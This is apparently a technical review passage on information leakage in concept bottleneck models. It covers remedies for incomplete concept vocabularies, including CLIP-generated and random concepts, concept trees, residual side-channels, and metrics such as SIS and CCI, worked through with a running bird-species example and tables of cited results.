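Rounding normally stops units from learning to carry extra information, because a tiny change in a unit's score doesn't change the rounded value, so gradient descent gets no signal. Some methods estimate the signal anyway. Havasi and colleagues used one to train extra, unnamed yes/no units on the task, and these units recovered the information that deleted concepts had held, so yes/no units can learn to carry missing information. Any conclusion about *named* units here comes from arithmetic, not an experiment.

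Suppose the task is only to say whether the tail is forked, and the model has a single hard wing unit. A unit that reports the wing correctly doesn't help with this task, so the task loss is 0.693 nats. A unit that outputs the tail instead brings the task loss to zero, but it is wrong about the wing for half of the birds. Its score for those birds only has to just cross 0.5, which adds a concept loss of 0.693 nats for each of them, or 0.347 averaged over all birds. Repurposing the unit therefore lowers the total loss for any λ below 2. It is easy to detect, though, because concept accuracy drops to 50%.

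Extra information is harder to detect when there are many units. Parisini and colleagues' 22 bird concepts give the 200 species only about 167 different profiles. To tell all 200 apart, training would need to flip one unit for each of about 33 species, giving each a profile that no other species has. There are over four million possible profiles, so unused ones are easy to find. The flips would make less than 1% of all concept values wrong, and a head trained on the altered profiles could identify every species.

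A unit can carry extra information with even less added concept loss when its concept is hidden. If the wing is out of view, a wing unit that outputs 0.49 for a plain tail and 0.51 for a forked one adds only 0.0002 nats to the concept loss, and rounding turns the two values into "no" and "yes". Concept accuracy on these photographs stays at 50%, the best possible. If the encoder is precise enough, joint training through a threshold could make this leak easier to use than it is in a soft unit, because rounding amplifies the difference.

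Published claims about hard models conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a 2021 paper as finding that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. The digit experiments of Lockhart and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their encoders were trained without task labels. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also treats hard models as leaky. It proposes a design without a separate head, in which class labels directly supervise the concept predictions.

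Knowing how the encoder was trained is therefore more useful for judging a model than the word "hard". If task errors could influence the encoder's training, one can check for extra information by estimating I(Y;Ĉ|C) from the rounded values, especially on images where a concept is hidden or ambiguous.

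## Enlarging the vocabulary

The most direct remedy for an incomplete vocabulary is to add the missing concept. If the black-wing model gains a second named unit, "forked tail", the head can predict the species perfectly from two exact units, so the concept loss and the task loss can both be zero. Neither loss can go below zero, so leaking can no longer lower the total at any λ.

### When a new concept helps

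A new concept N helps if it reduces I(Y;X|C), the information about the answer that the input adds to the named concepts. When the input fully determines N,

I(Y;X|C,N) = I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;N|C)

The last term is the information N adds when the other concepts are already known. For "forked tail" it is 1 bit, which leaves nothing missing. A rough substitute such as "long tail" adds less. If it agrees with "forked tail" for 90% of birds of either kind, it supplies 0.53 bits. Because 0.47 bits are still missing, leaking can still lower the task loss by up to 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 without the new concept.

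A designer can estimate I(Y;N|C) by training two heads, one on the true values of the old concepts and one on those of the old and new concepts together, and subtracting the second head's held-out cross-entropy from the first's. This requires labels for N on only a sample of images. A concept with an estimate near zero may still be useful, because some concepts help only in combination, as in Yeh and colleagues' example of telling whether an odd number of concepts are present.

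Adding an irrelevant concept leaves the incentive to leak unchanged and adds a unit that can carry the leak. Suppose the second concept is "facing left", which has nothing to do with species. I(Y;X|C) is still 1 bit. The wing unit can now stay exact while the new unit outputs 0.1 or 0.3 for birds facing right and 0.7 or 0.9 for birds facing left, depending on the tail. A nonlinear head can recover the tail from those values. If training sums the concept losses, this leak lowers the total loss when λ is below 3.0, as before. If training averages them, the extra unit halves the weight of each concept loss, and the limit rises to 6.0.

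A concept that the photographs barely show is worse. If "female" is equally likely to be true or false for every picture, its unit can carry information about the tail with almost no increase in concept loss, as the wing unit can when the wing is out of view. A longer list is therefore safer only if the new concepts cover what the old ones left out, since Parisini and colleagues count an incomplete set of concepts among the primary causes of leakage.

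### Concepts without annotators

Labelling every image for a new concept is expensive, so in 2023 several groups replaced the annotators with pretrained models. Most of these designs rely on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and turns a phrase into another list of the same length. Matching pictures and phrases get similar embeddings. The score of phrase i for an image is

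s_i = w_i · z

where z is the image's embedding and w_i is the phrase's embedding, scaled to length 1. A linear head then learns to predict the answer from the scores. Nobody labels any concepts, and the image encoder stays frozen.

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the main designs, which differ in where their phrases come from. Post-hoc models take words related to the class names from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. LaBo uses a language model to describe each class, then selects a subset of the descriptions. Label-free models also use a language model, but they train a new layer to reproduce CLIP's scores from the activations of any image network, not just CLIP's.

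These vocabularies can grow to thousands of phrases with little effort, but a phrase may not describe anything visible. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free model. The scores also can't be checked against true concept values unless people label some images.

The table compares these models with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. The figures come from *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), which uses a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings throughout.

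| Dataset | Phrases | Linear probe | LaBo | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 200 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| UCF101 (101 human actions) | 202 | 95.0% | 84.6% | 79.2% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 71.7% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 75.3% | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.8% |

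LaBo trails the probe by 4 to 10 percentage points on the first five datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga takes such gaps as a sign that generated vocabularies still lack information present in the images. He adds that the method needs concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the domain, which rules out many specialised tasks.

On ImageNet, the gap nearly disappears with generated vocabularies. Random phrases also close it, as the last column shows, so this result is not evidence that generated vocabularies work better than random ones.

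### Random words that work as well

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, made nonsense phrases by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary. They compared these with visual features that the language model GPT-3 listed for each class. For both sets, CLIP scored each phrase and a linear head predicted the class.

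| Dataset | 4 nonsense phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | 512 nonsense phrases | 512 GPT-3 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Cars | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The meaning of the phrases makes a large difference when there are four of them, but with 512 the difference is less than 3 percentage points on birds and less than 1 on the other four datasets. Three further datasets, of flowers, food and pets, gave similar results.

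Yan and colleagues also tried meaningful but similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These performed better than random words in small vocabularies but worse in large ones. Variety evidently mattered more than relevance once there were enough phrases.

The objection to generated vocabularies is therefore that a model's accuracy is weak evidence that it uses the concepts named. The model may answer correctly and list plausible reasons, but it would have given almost the same answers with a list of gibberish of the same length. A user who reads "long, slender bill" as the reason for a prediction can't be sure that the bill affected it.

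People often cite *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) in support of this objection, but its setup was different. Roth and colleagues trained no head and kept the class name in every phrase, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". CLIP then picked the class whose phrases matched the image best on average. Over eight datasets, GPT-3's descriptions gave 58.56% accuracy and random words or characters gave 58.57%, compared with 57.34% for the class name alone.

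Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of a prompt. When they used only the best-matching description for each class instead of the average, accuracy fell. Their results are evidence that the content of the descriptions contributes little, but they don't show leakage through a bottleneck, because the prompts included the class name.

### Why random concepts preserve the answer

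The scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the image embedding, and enough weighted sums determine the numbers themselves. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for the wing (+1 if black, −1 if not) and one for the tail (+1 if forked, −1 if plain). Two nonsense phrases might give these scores:

s₁ = 0.8 × wing + 0.6 × tail

s₂ = 0.6 × wing − 0.8 × tail

Neither phrase mentions birds, but 0.6s₁ − 0.8s₂ equals the tail and 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ equals the wing. A linear head can learn those weights and so identify all four species. Even s₁ alone has a different value for each species (1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4).

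Wang and Paschke state the general result as their Proposition 4.1. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in a d-dimensional embedding, random concept scores keep them separable with high probability once the number of concepts is proportional to d. Srivastava and colleagues had earlier worked out what happens with fewer concepts. Suppose an ideal head would apply weights w to the embedding. With k concepts the head can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the k concept vectors, and k random directions cover on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The expected squared error in the head's output is therefore at most

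V(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero from k = d onwards. V is the largest variance of the embeddings along any direction.

In practice, a classifier can do well with far fewer than d random concepts. On CIFAR-10, where d is 512, Wang and Paschke's flat model reached 84.0% accuracy with 32 random phrases, 89.8% with 64 and 91.3% with 128. A classifier only has to rank the right class first, and with ten dissimilar classes it can tolerate a lot of error. At 512 phrases the model reached 92.6%, still 2 points below the linear probe. Phrase embeddings tend to resemble one another more than random directions do, which probably leaves some parts of the image embedding too faint in the scores for training to use.

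This argument doesn't depend on what the phrases mean, so it also applies to sensible ones. It also doesn't assume that training repurposes a unit, since the encoder is frozen. The leakage is incidental, as with Mahinpei and colleagues' random planes through pixel space, and there is enough of it to recover almost everything in the embedding.

For the same reason, the gap between a generated vocabulary and the linear probe is a poor measure of missing concepts. A head with 60 input scores loses most of the 512 dimensions whatever the phrases describe, while a head with 1,000 loses almost none. It is better to compare the vocabulary with the same number of random phrases. In the first table, LaBo's phrases add a good deal on birds, where they beat random phrases by 13 percentage points, but on TinyImageNet they lead by only 1 point.

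### Limiting the concepts behind each answer

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models only at the same number of effective concepts. This is the average number of concepts a class uses, calculated as the number of nonzero weights in the head divided by the number of classes. Training with a penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, and the designer then deletes the smallest remaining ones until the model reaches the target. Srivastava and colleagues prefer a target of five because a person can check five concepts per decision.

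The table gives accuracy at five effective concepts. VLG-CBM is the paper's own model. The first three columns use CLIP as the image encoder, and the last uses ResNet-18, an ordinary image network.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 67.6% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 84.1% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
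| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, the limit works largely as intended, and random units fall well behind. With ResNet-18, random units beat the label-free model by 15 percentage points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. ResNet-18's activations probably separate the bird species so well already that five arbitrary combinations of those activations are enough.

The limit also applies to each class rather than to the whole model, so a head with 512 random units can choose a different five for each of 200 species. There are about 290 billion possible sets of five, and the choice depends on the task labels. The method of Yan and colleagues, which uses one list of phrases for every class, had only five phrases in total and identified 3.6% of the birds. The metric counts five effective concepts in both cases.

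Limiting the number of effective concepts reduces how far weak leaks can add up across units, but even a limit of one wouldn't stop a leak within a unit. The leaking "black wing" unit identifies all four species through a single number, so no class uses more than one concept.

Training a model to use only a few concepts per class makes short explanations more faithful. Many interfaces show a user only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those from Yan and colleagues' method. The deleted weights had therefore determined many of the predictions. Only 0.12% of predictions changed in VLG-CBM, which had been trained with the limit in place.

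### Tying concepts to image regions

VLG-CBM also takes its concept labels from an object detector instead of CLIP's scores. A language model first lists candidate features for each class. The detector, Grounding DINO, then searches each training image for the features listed for that image's class and draws a box around every match. The method drops boxes below a confidence threshold, along with any concept that never gets a box. The remaining boxes give each image a yes or no for every concept, and the encoder learns from these labels. The method also crops some training images to a single box and labels them with that box's concept alone, which trains the encoder to use the part of the image where the concept appears.

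This removes phrases like "loud music", which name nothing in an image that a bounding box could be drawn around. It also labels individual images, so a designer can apply the usual tests, such as those for completeness and concepts-task leakage.

But the labels contain information about the class, because the detector looks only for features listed for the image's own class. Suppose the language model lists "black wing" for the fork-tailed black species but omits it for the plain-tailed one. Every photograph of the plain-tailed species is then labelled as lacking black wings, even if its wings are black. The "black wing" label now means "black wing and forked tail", and a unit that learns it perfectly appears exact on a leakage score that compares the unit with its label. Only labels from people, or from a detector that searches every image for every concept, would reveal the problem.

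Better labels don't change what the units can carry. VLG-CBM passes unbounded scores to its head, and incidental leakage can occur even though its encoder isn't trained on task errors. VLG-CBM's higher accuracy at five concepts is consistent with more accurate concepts, but it doesn't measure how much unnamed information remains.

### Splitting the decision into steps

Wang and Paschke divide the vocabulary among the steps of a decision in their Concept Flow Models. They average the image embeddings of each class, repeatedly group the most similar classes into a tree, and remove branching points that separate their classes poorly. A language model names the groups. Each branching point gets its own small set of phrases, and the probability of taking a branch depends only on those phrases' scores. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities leading to it, multiplied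 by a learned correction. For a photograph of a cat, the model first chooses between animals and vehicles, so phrases about car doors aren't used in the later choice between cats and dogs.

By Proposition 4.1, random phrases have to preserve separability at every branching point. With m branching points, the number of phrases needed rises from the order of d to the order of md. Wang and Paschke tested this with four branching points (five for ImageNet) and the same phrase budgets as before.

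| Dataset | LaBo (flat) | Tree, chosen phrases | Tree, random phrases | Effective concepts, flat and tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.6% | 76.5% | 58 and 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 72.3% | 62.0% | 184 and 55 |
| Actions (UCF101) | 84.6% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 191 and 46 |
| Birds (CUB) | 65.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 358 and 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9% | 70.8% | 64.9% | 369 and 92 |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 868 and 339 |

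The tree matches LaBo's accuracy with far fewer concepts per class, and random phrases do worse in it than in a flat model. Much of that difference arises because the tree divides its phrases among branching points. On CIFAR-10, a tree with 64 random phrases, 16 at each of four branching points, scored 76.0%, about the same as the 76.9% for a flat model with only 16 in total.

Its advantage is that sensible phrases lose little from the division. When both models were limited to five effective concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 90.7% accuracy and a flat post-hoc model reached 85.9%. On ImageNet, with about 200 phrases per branching point, the benefit is smaller, and random phrases come within about 3 points of chosen ones.

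A tree also assumes that the classes nest. The four species in the black-wing example don't, because either kind of wing can go with either kind of tail. If the tree splits first by wing, it needs a phrase for the tail on both branches. If no such phrase exists, the scores of other phrases have to encode the difference between the tails, as in a flat model.

Wang and Paschke's examples show that a correct path can rest on the wrong concepts. Their model recognised a photograph of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk" with a path probability of 98.8%. The top phrases for its first step included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", neither of which fits the picture. They suspect that the second came from the word "clean" in the class name. If those two scores contributed to the decision, they did so by carrying information other than what their names describe.

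### Naming what the model has already found

The methods so far start with words and then test whether they help. Another approach lets training find the useful directions in the embedding first and looks for their names afterwards.

Yan and colleagues train a small set of vectors to predict the class, with a penalty that keeps them close to the region where phrase embeddings lie. They then replace each vector with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's list. With 32 phrases chosen this way, a head identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 40.6% for 32 phrases drawn evenly from the same list. Without the penalty it identified 55.9%, presumably because the vectors were further from any phrase and replacing them lost more.

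That loss is the part of each vector that the list had no words for. Some of it may remain in the scores. With 312 chosen phrases, accuracy was 65.2%, while a head trained on people's yes/no labels for CUB's 312 attributes reached 47.4%. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels. It could also arise because graded scores can carry information that their names don't describe. Task accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

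Shang and colleagues' Incremental Residual models extend an existing vocabulary. They first add a set of unnamed vectors to the head. Each training step trains the head on the named concepts alone, then freezes those weights and trains the unnamed vectors to supply what is still missing.

The model then converts the unnamed vectors one at a time. It deletes one of them and adds a new vector to the named vocabulary, starting near the average of the existing concepts. While this vector learns to help with the task, an extra loss pulls it towards a bank of candidate words:

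L_sim = 1 − (average of the M highest cosine similarities between the vector and the candidates)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After each conversion, the remaining unnamed vectors adjust, and the process repeats until every vector has been converted. Shang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of unrestricted models on several datasets.

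The closer a vector is to the embedding of its name, the more of the vector the name covers. The loss rewards similarity but doesn't require an exact match. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "black wing" has a component at right angles to it that is about 44% of the vector's length. If that remainder points towards the tail, the score in the two-number example is 0.9 × wing + 0.44 × tail. Its values for the four species are 1.34, 0.46, −0.46 and −1.34, so the unit named "black wing" again identifies all four. Replacing the vector with the embedding of its name would remove the remainder, along with any accuracy that depended on it.

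Two other kinds of information stay unnamed: how concepts combine, and what the named scores already leak. The candidate bank holds single nouns and adjectives, because Shang and colleagues want simple concepts that many classes share. It may contain "forked" and "tail", but a linear head that adds up their scores can't distinguish a forked tail from a plain tail beside a forked branch. Leaked information stays unnamed because the first part of each step extracts all it can from the named scores, so the unnamed vectors learn only what is left. If the "black wing" score already carries the information about the tail, nothing in training pushes the model to add a tail concept.

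De Santis and colleagues (2026) draw the vocabulary from the trained model itself. If a network has learned to tell the four species apart, its activations must differ between forked and plain tails, and a search of those activations could find the difference even if nobody had thought of tails. One search tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few active features at a time. Someone or something still has to describe each feature, typically from the images that activate it most, and that description may not fit the weaker responses that the head also uses. Features that nobody can describe stay unnamed. The search is also limited to what the network has learned. If the original network did not encode tails, its features could explain all of its outputs without including a concept for the tail.

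## Adding an unnamed residual channel

A designer who can't name or label the missing concept can still add a residual channel to carry the missing information separately from the named units. The channel is a set of extra activations that the encoder computes from the input and passes to the head alongside those units. These activations have no concept labels, so training adjusts them only to reduce task error.

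Suppose we add one unnamed number, r, to the black-wing model. If r represents the tail and the wing unit still matches its label exactly, the head can identify all four species, and both losses are zero. Leaking the tail through the wing unit, with the outputs used earlier, would then add 0.231λ to the total loss without improving species prediction. Adding r therefore removes the incentive to leak tail information through the wing unit. A "forked tail" concept would do the same but would require tail labels.

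### Two solutions with the same loss

But r can also carry more than the tail. If it takes a different value for each of the four species, the head can predict the species from r alone and ignore the wing unit. The wing unit still becomes exact because it is trained on its own labels. Both losses are again zero, so no value of λ favours one solution over the other.

The two models respond differently when someone corrects a named unit. Suppose a photograph shows a bird with black wings and a forked tail, but the evening light makes the encoder mistake the wings for brown. Both models pick the fork-tailed species without black wings. Correcting the wing unit leads to the right species in the model where r carries only the tail. The correction has no effect in the model where r carries the species, because r still indicates the wrong one.

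Parisini and colleagues warn that a model which relies too heavily on an unnamed residual channel becomes equivalent to an end-to-end network without concept supervision. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the channel as another concept representation that all the concepts share and that can leak information like any other.

### Where the extra capacity sits

The simplest design is the hybrid model of Mahinpei and colleagues. It appends unnamed activations ψ(x) to the concept predictions ĉ, and the head computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)). Correcting a concept overwrites its entry in ĉ and leaves ψ(x) unchanged.

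A post-hoc model with a residual starts from a trained network. The designer first fits an interpretable head to the concept scores, then a second predictor to the network's full activations to supply what the head misses. The model adds the two outputs. Fitting in this order makes it more likely that the residual carries only the tail, but doesn't guarantee it. If the wing predictions are right for only 90% of photographs, the head learns to give the predicted colour odds of 9 to 1. A residual that predicts wing colour more accurately can lower the task loss by overriding the wing unit, but it can then also override a person's correction to that unit. If the residual gives the wrong colour odds of 99 to 1, that colour still has odds of 11 to 1 after the correction.

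A concept embedding model hides the extra capacity inside the concepts. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent". From this pair the model computes a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the two vectors,

ĉʷ = p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻

and passes the mixed vectors for all concepts to the head. A correction sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Concept labels supervise only p, so the vectors can hold anything else as long as p can still be computed from them.

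Suppose the vectors for "black wing" have three entries. The first is always 1 in the "present" vector and −1 in the "absent" vector. The second is the same in both vectors: 1 for a forked tail and −1 for a plain one. The third is the encoder's score for black wings, from which the model computes p. In the evening photograph this score is −2, so p is 0.12 and the mixed vector is (−0.76, 1, −2). Correcting the wing sets p to 1, which changes the mixed vector to (1, 1, −2). A head that uses the first two entries now predicts the right species, but one that uses only the last two gives the same output as before, even though both entries come from a vector named "black wing".

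Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that these designs all predict concepts and a channel z from the input, then predict the answer from both. This structure also covers models in which an unnamed part of the network picks or writes a logic rule for each image and then applies it to the concepts. The rule could simply be "the answer is yes", in which case the unnamed part determines the answer and the concepts play no role, even though the explanation looks complete.

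### What the concept vectors carry

Experiments by Parisini and colleagues on concept embedding models provide the most direct evidence that information can move elsewhere when concept supervision increases. The researchers first cite an earlier result on the bird dataset, where removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed task accuracy. The remaining vectors probably supplied much of the information that the missing concepts would have provided.

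To measure this, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the answer each mixed vector removes, then average over concepts. Models with a higher average had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy didn't correlate with task accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues then increased concept supervision by raising λ and by raising p_int, the probability that training replaces a predicted concept with its true value. The leakage scores of the concept *probabilities* fell, much as they do in ordinary bottleneck models. But the *vectors* became more informative about the other named concepts, and no setting improved concept learning while reducing that extra information. They conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors.

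The two changes appear together in the same models, but the scores don't show whether any particular information moved from one place to the other. Stronger supervision also makes each vector more informative about its own concept, which is enough to make it more informative about any correlated concepts. The score for the vectors covers only named concepts, so it can't show where information about a missing concept goes.

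Training with random corrections creates a further effect, which Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. For a bird with black wings, the "present" vector is "aligned" with the truth and the "absent" vector is not. A correction during training gives the head only the aligned vector, so storing more about the answer there lowers the task loss. They measure the effect with

[Ĩ(aligned ĉ⁺) − Ĩ(unaligned ĉ⁺)] + [Ĩ(aligned ĉ⁻) − Ĩ(unaligned ĉ⁻)]

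where Ĩ is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the vectors resolve. The score lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value indicates alignment leakage. It was clearly positive on the three-number task and on birds, especially at high λ and p_int. The effect didn't appear on the two shape datasets or on skin lesions.

Where alignment leakage occurs, a good response to corrections is weaker evidence that the head uses the concept, because the correction may help by selecting the vector that holds more information about the answer. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why concept embedding models respond well to corrections if training included them and only mildly if it didn't. Alignment leakage also makes what-if questions less reliable. To see how the model would classify the same bird without black wings, a user selects the unaligned vector, which may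 hold little information about the tail.

### Measuring reliance on the channel

Debot and Marra measure reliance on the channel by switching it off, which means replacing its activations with a value that doesn't depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of the model's answers that stay the same. In the black-wing example, a head that uses r only for the tail is left with two possible species when r is off, so its SIS is 0.5. A head that reads the species from r is left with four, so its SIS is 0.25.

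A score of 1 is the wrong target if the vocabulary is incomplete and the model is supposed to make up for it. With the channel off, accuracy can't exceed A_C, the best that the concept predictions allow. Every correct answer that becomes wrong is also a changed answer, so a model with accuracy A satisfies

SIS ≤ 1 − (A − A_C)

In the example, the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the model whose channel carries only the tail already has the best score possible for a perfectly accurate model.

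Debot and Marra also give a formula for the margin of error. In their example, 1,000 test images give a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, but the formula gives 4.3 points. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 images.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a different measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI). It applies the Shapley value, described earlier for sharing out completeness, to just two players, the concepts and the channel:

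CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z)

φ_c is how much the concepts reduce the prediction loss, averaged over adding them before and after the channel, and φ_z is the same for the channel. If r carries only the tail, the concepts and the channel each contribute 1 bit in either order, so CCI is 0.5. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. The best possible model in this example just misses that threshold, so a sensible threshold has to depend on how much the vocabulary leaves out.

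SIS can miss a head that behaves differently when the channel is off. Suppose a head reads the species from r when r looks normal, but uses the wing unit when r has its neutral "off" value. Its SIS is 0.5, the same as for the tail-only solution, but corrections don't work. This could happen with channels made of continuous activations, because Debot and Marra turn them off by setting them to a single average or learned value. A designer can expose such a head by giving it the value of r from another photograph chosen at random. The CCI values in the table assume this substitution.

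| What the head uses the channel for | SIS, neutral value | SIS, value from another photograph | CCI | Do corrections work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| The species | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | no |
| The species, with the wing unit as a fallback | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | no |

### Training a model to rely less on the channel

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss,

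β × D(answer with the channel on, answer with it off)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. One option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the black-wing example it is 0.5 if the channel supplies the tail and 0.75 if it supplies the species. Any β above zero therefore breaks the tie in favour of the first solution, although it doesn't exclude the head with a fallback, whose distance is also 0.5.

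If β is too large, the penalty suppresses the tail as well. Suppose the head assigns probability q to the right species and 1 − q to the species with the other tail. The task loss plus the penalty is then −ln q + β(q − 0.5). This sum is lowest at q = 1 for β up to 1, at q = 1/β for β between 1 and 2, and at q = 0.5 for any larger β. Accuracy would stay at 100% until β reaches 2 and then fall to 50%.

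Debot and Marra tested the penalty on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as "gray hair" and tasks such as predicting whether a face carries the label "young". With a linear head, the most accurate model trained without the penalty reached 84.94%, and the most accurate trained with it reached 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed activations in the first model and to concepts such as gray hair in the second. The difference of 0.19 percentage points doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall if the channel were removed altogether.

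A linear head made the trade-off much worse on the task of adding two handwritten digits. The concepts name both digits and so determine the sum, but a linear head can't combine them correctly. Most of the models with limited heads were either accurate and fully dependent on the channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. A low SIS can therefore mean the head is too simple.

Deleting the residual channel guarantees a perfect score, but that score results from the architecture and doesn't measure the quality of the concepts. In a language model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), deleting the channel lowered the HellaSwag score, which measures everyday reasoning, from about 0.36 to 0.31.

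Kalampalikis and colleagues instead switch off the whole channel at random during training. While it is off, a head that uses the wing unit has a task loss of 0.693 nats, compared with 1.386 for one that ignores it. Random switching therefore discourages a head from ignoring the concepts, but it doesn't reward giving up the tail. This may explain why Debot and Marra found that it raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy.

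Kalampalikis and colleagues tested their model on small pictures of clothing, with eight concepts such as "tops". The true concept values allow only 60.0% accuracy, because several garments share the same concepts. The model reached 57.1% without a channel and 92.4% with one, close to the 92.7% of an unrestricted network. The channel's numbers, one for each class, varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which can't be identified from the concepts alone. They stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses, where the concepts are enough. This suggests that the channel mostly supplied information missing from the concepts.

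Accuracy can stay stable while a model shifts much of its reliance from the concepts to the residual channel. On birds, accuracy stayed nearly constant with up to 55% of the concepts removed, but reliance on the concepts, measured by CCI, decreased. When training switched the channel off 10% of the time, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were gone. When training switched it off 80% of the time, CCI stayed above 0.5 even with only about 10% of the concepts left.

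These experiments give little information about whether the channel reduces the unnamed information in the named units. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added it to an ordinary bottleneck model, concept accuracy rose on three of four datasets, by up to 1.9 percentage points. On the clothing pictures, where the vocabulary was clearly incomplete, concept accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.1%. A better test would compare leakage in the named units with and without the channel.

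### Letting a correction update the channel

In the designs so far, correcting a concept leaves the residual channel unchanged. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) links the two. For each image, its model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores z_c and the residual scores z_r. The distribution has a mean μ for each score and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary together. The model draws scores from this distribution, turns them into random yes/no values and passes those to the head.

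When a person corrects all the concepts to scores z*, the residual scores follow the conditional distribution

z_r | z* ~ N( μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z* − μ_c), Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr )

The subscripts mark the blocks of Σ, so Σ_rc holds the covariances between residual and concept scores. The correction moves each residual in proportion to its covariance with the concepts and to how wrong the concept scores were.

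Suppose a wing score has mean −2 and variance 4, a residual score has mean −0.5 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Correcting the wing score to 3 moves the residual's mean to −0.5 + (1/4) × (3 + 2) = 0.75 and reduces its variance to 0.75. At the mean score, the probability that the residual is a "yes" rises from 0.38 to 0.68. That would be reasonable if black-winged birds usually had forked tails and neither feature was visible in the photograph. If wing color and tail shape are independent, the covariance should be zero, and correcting the wing should not change the prediction about the tail.

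Marcou and colleagues compared their model with others on birds and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs in 50 classes. They reduced the bird vocabulary from 112 concepts to 22 and the animal vocabulary from 85 to 9. Their model has 20 residual variables and an extra loss that simulates interventions. The table gives task accuracy before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
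|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear head on true concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Joint distribution, no residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual, without the extra loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual, with the extra loss | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

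With the reduced vocabularies, the residual raises accuracy by about 19 percentage points on birds and 23 on animals, compared with the same kind of model without one. With the full vocabularies, it adds less than 1 point. On animals, the model is far more accurate than a linear head given the true values of the 9 concepts, so it must use information beyond them.

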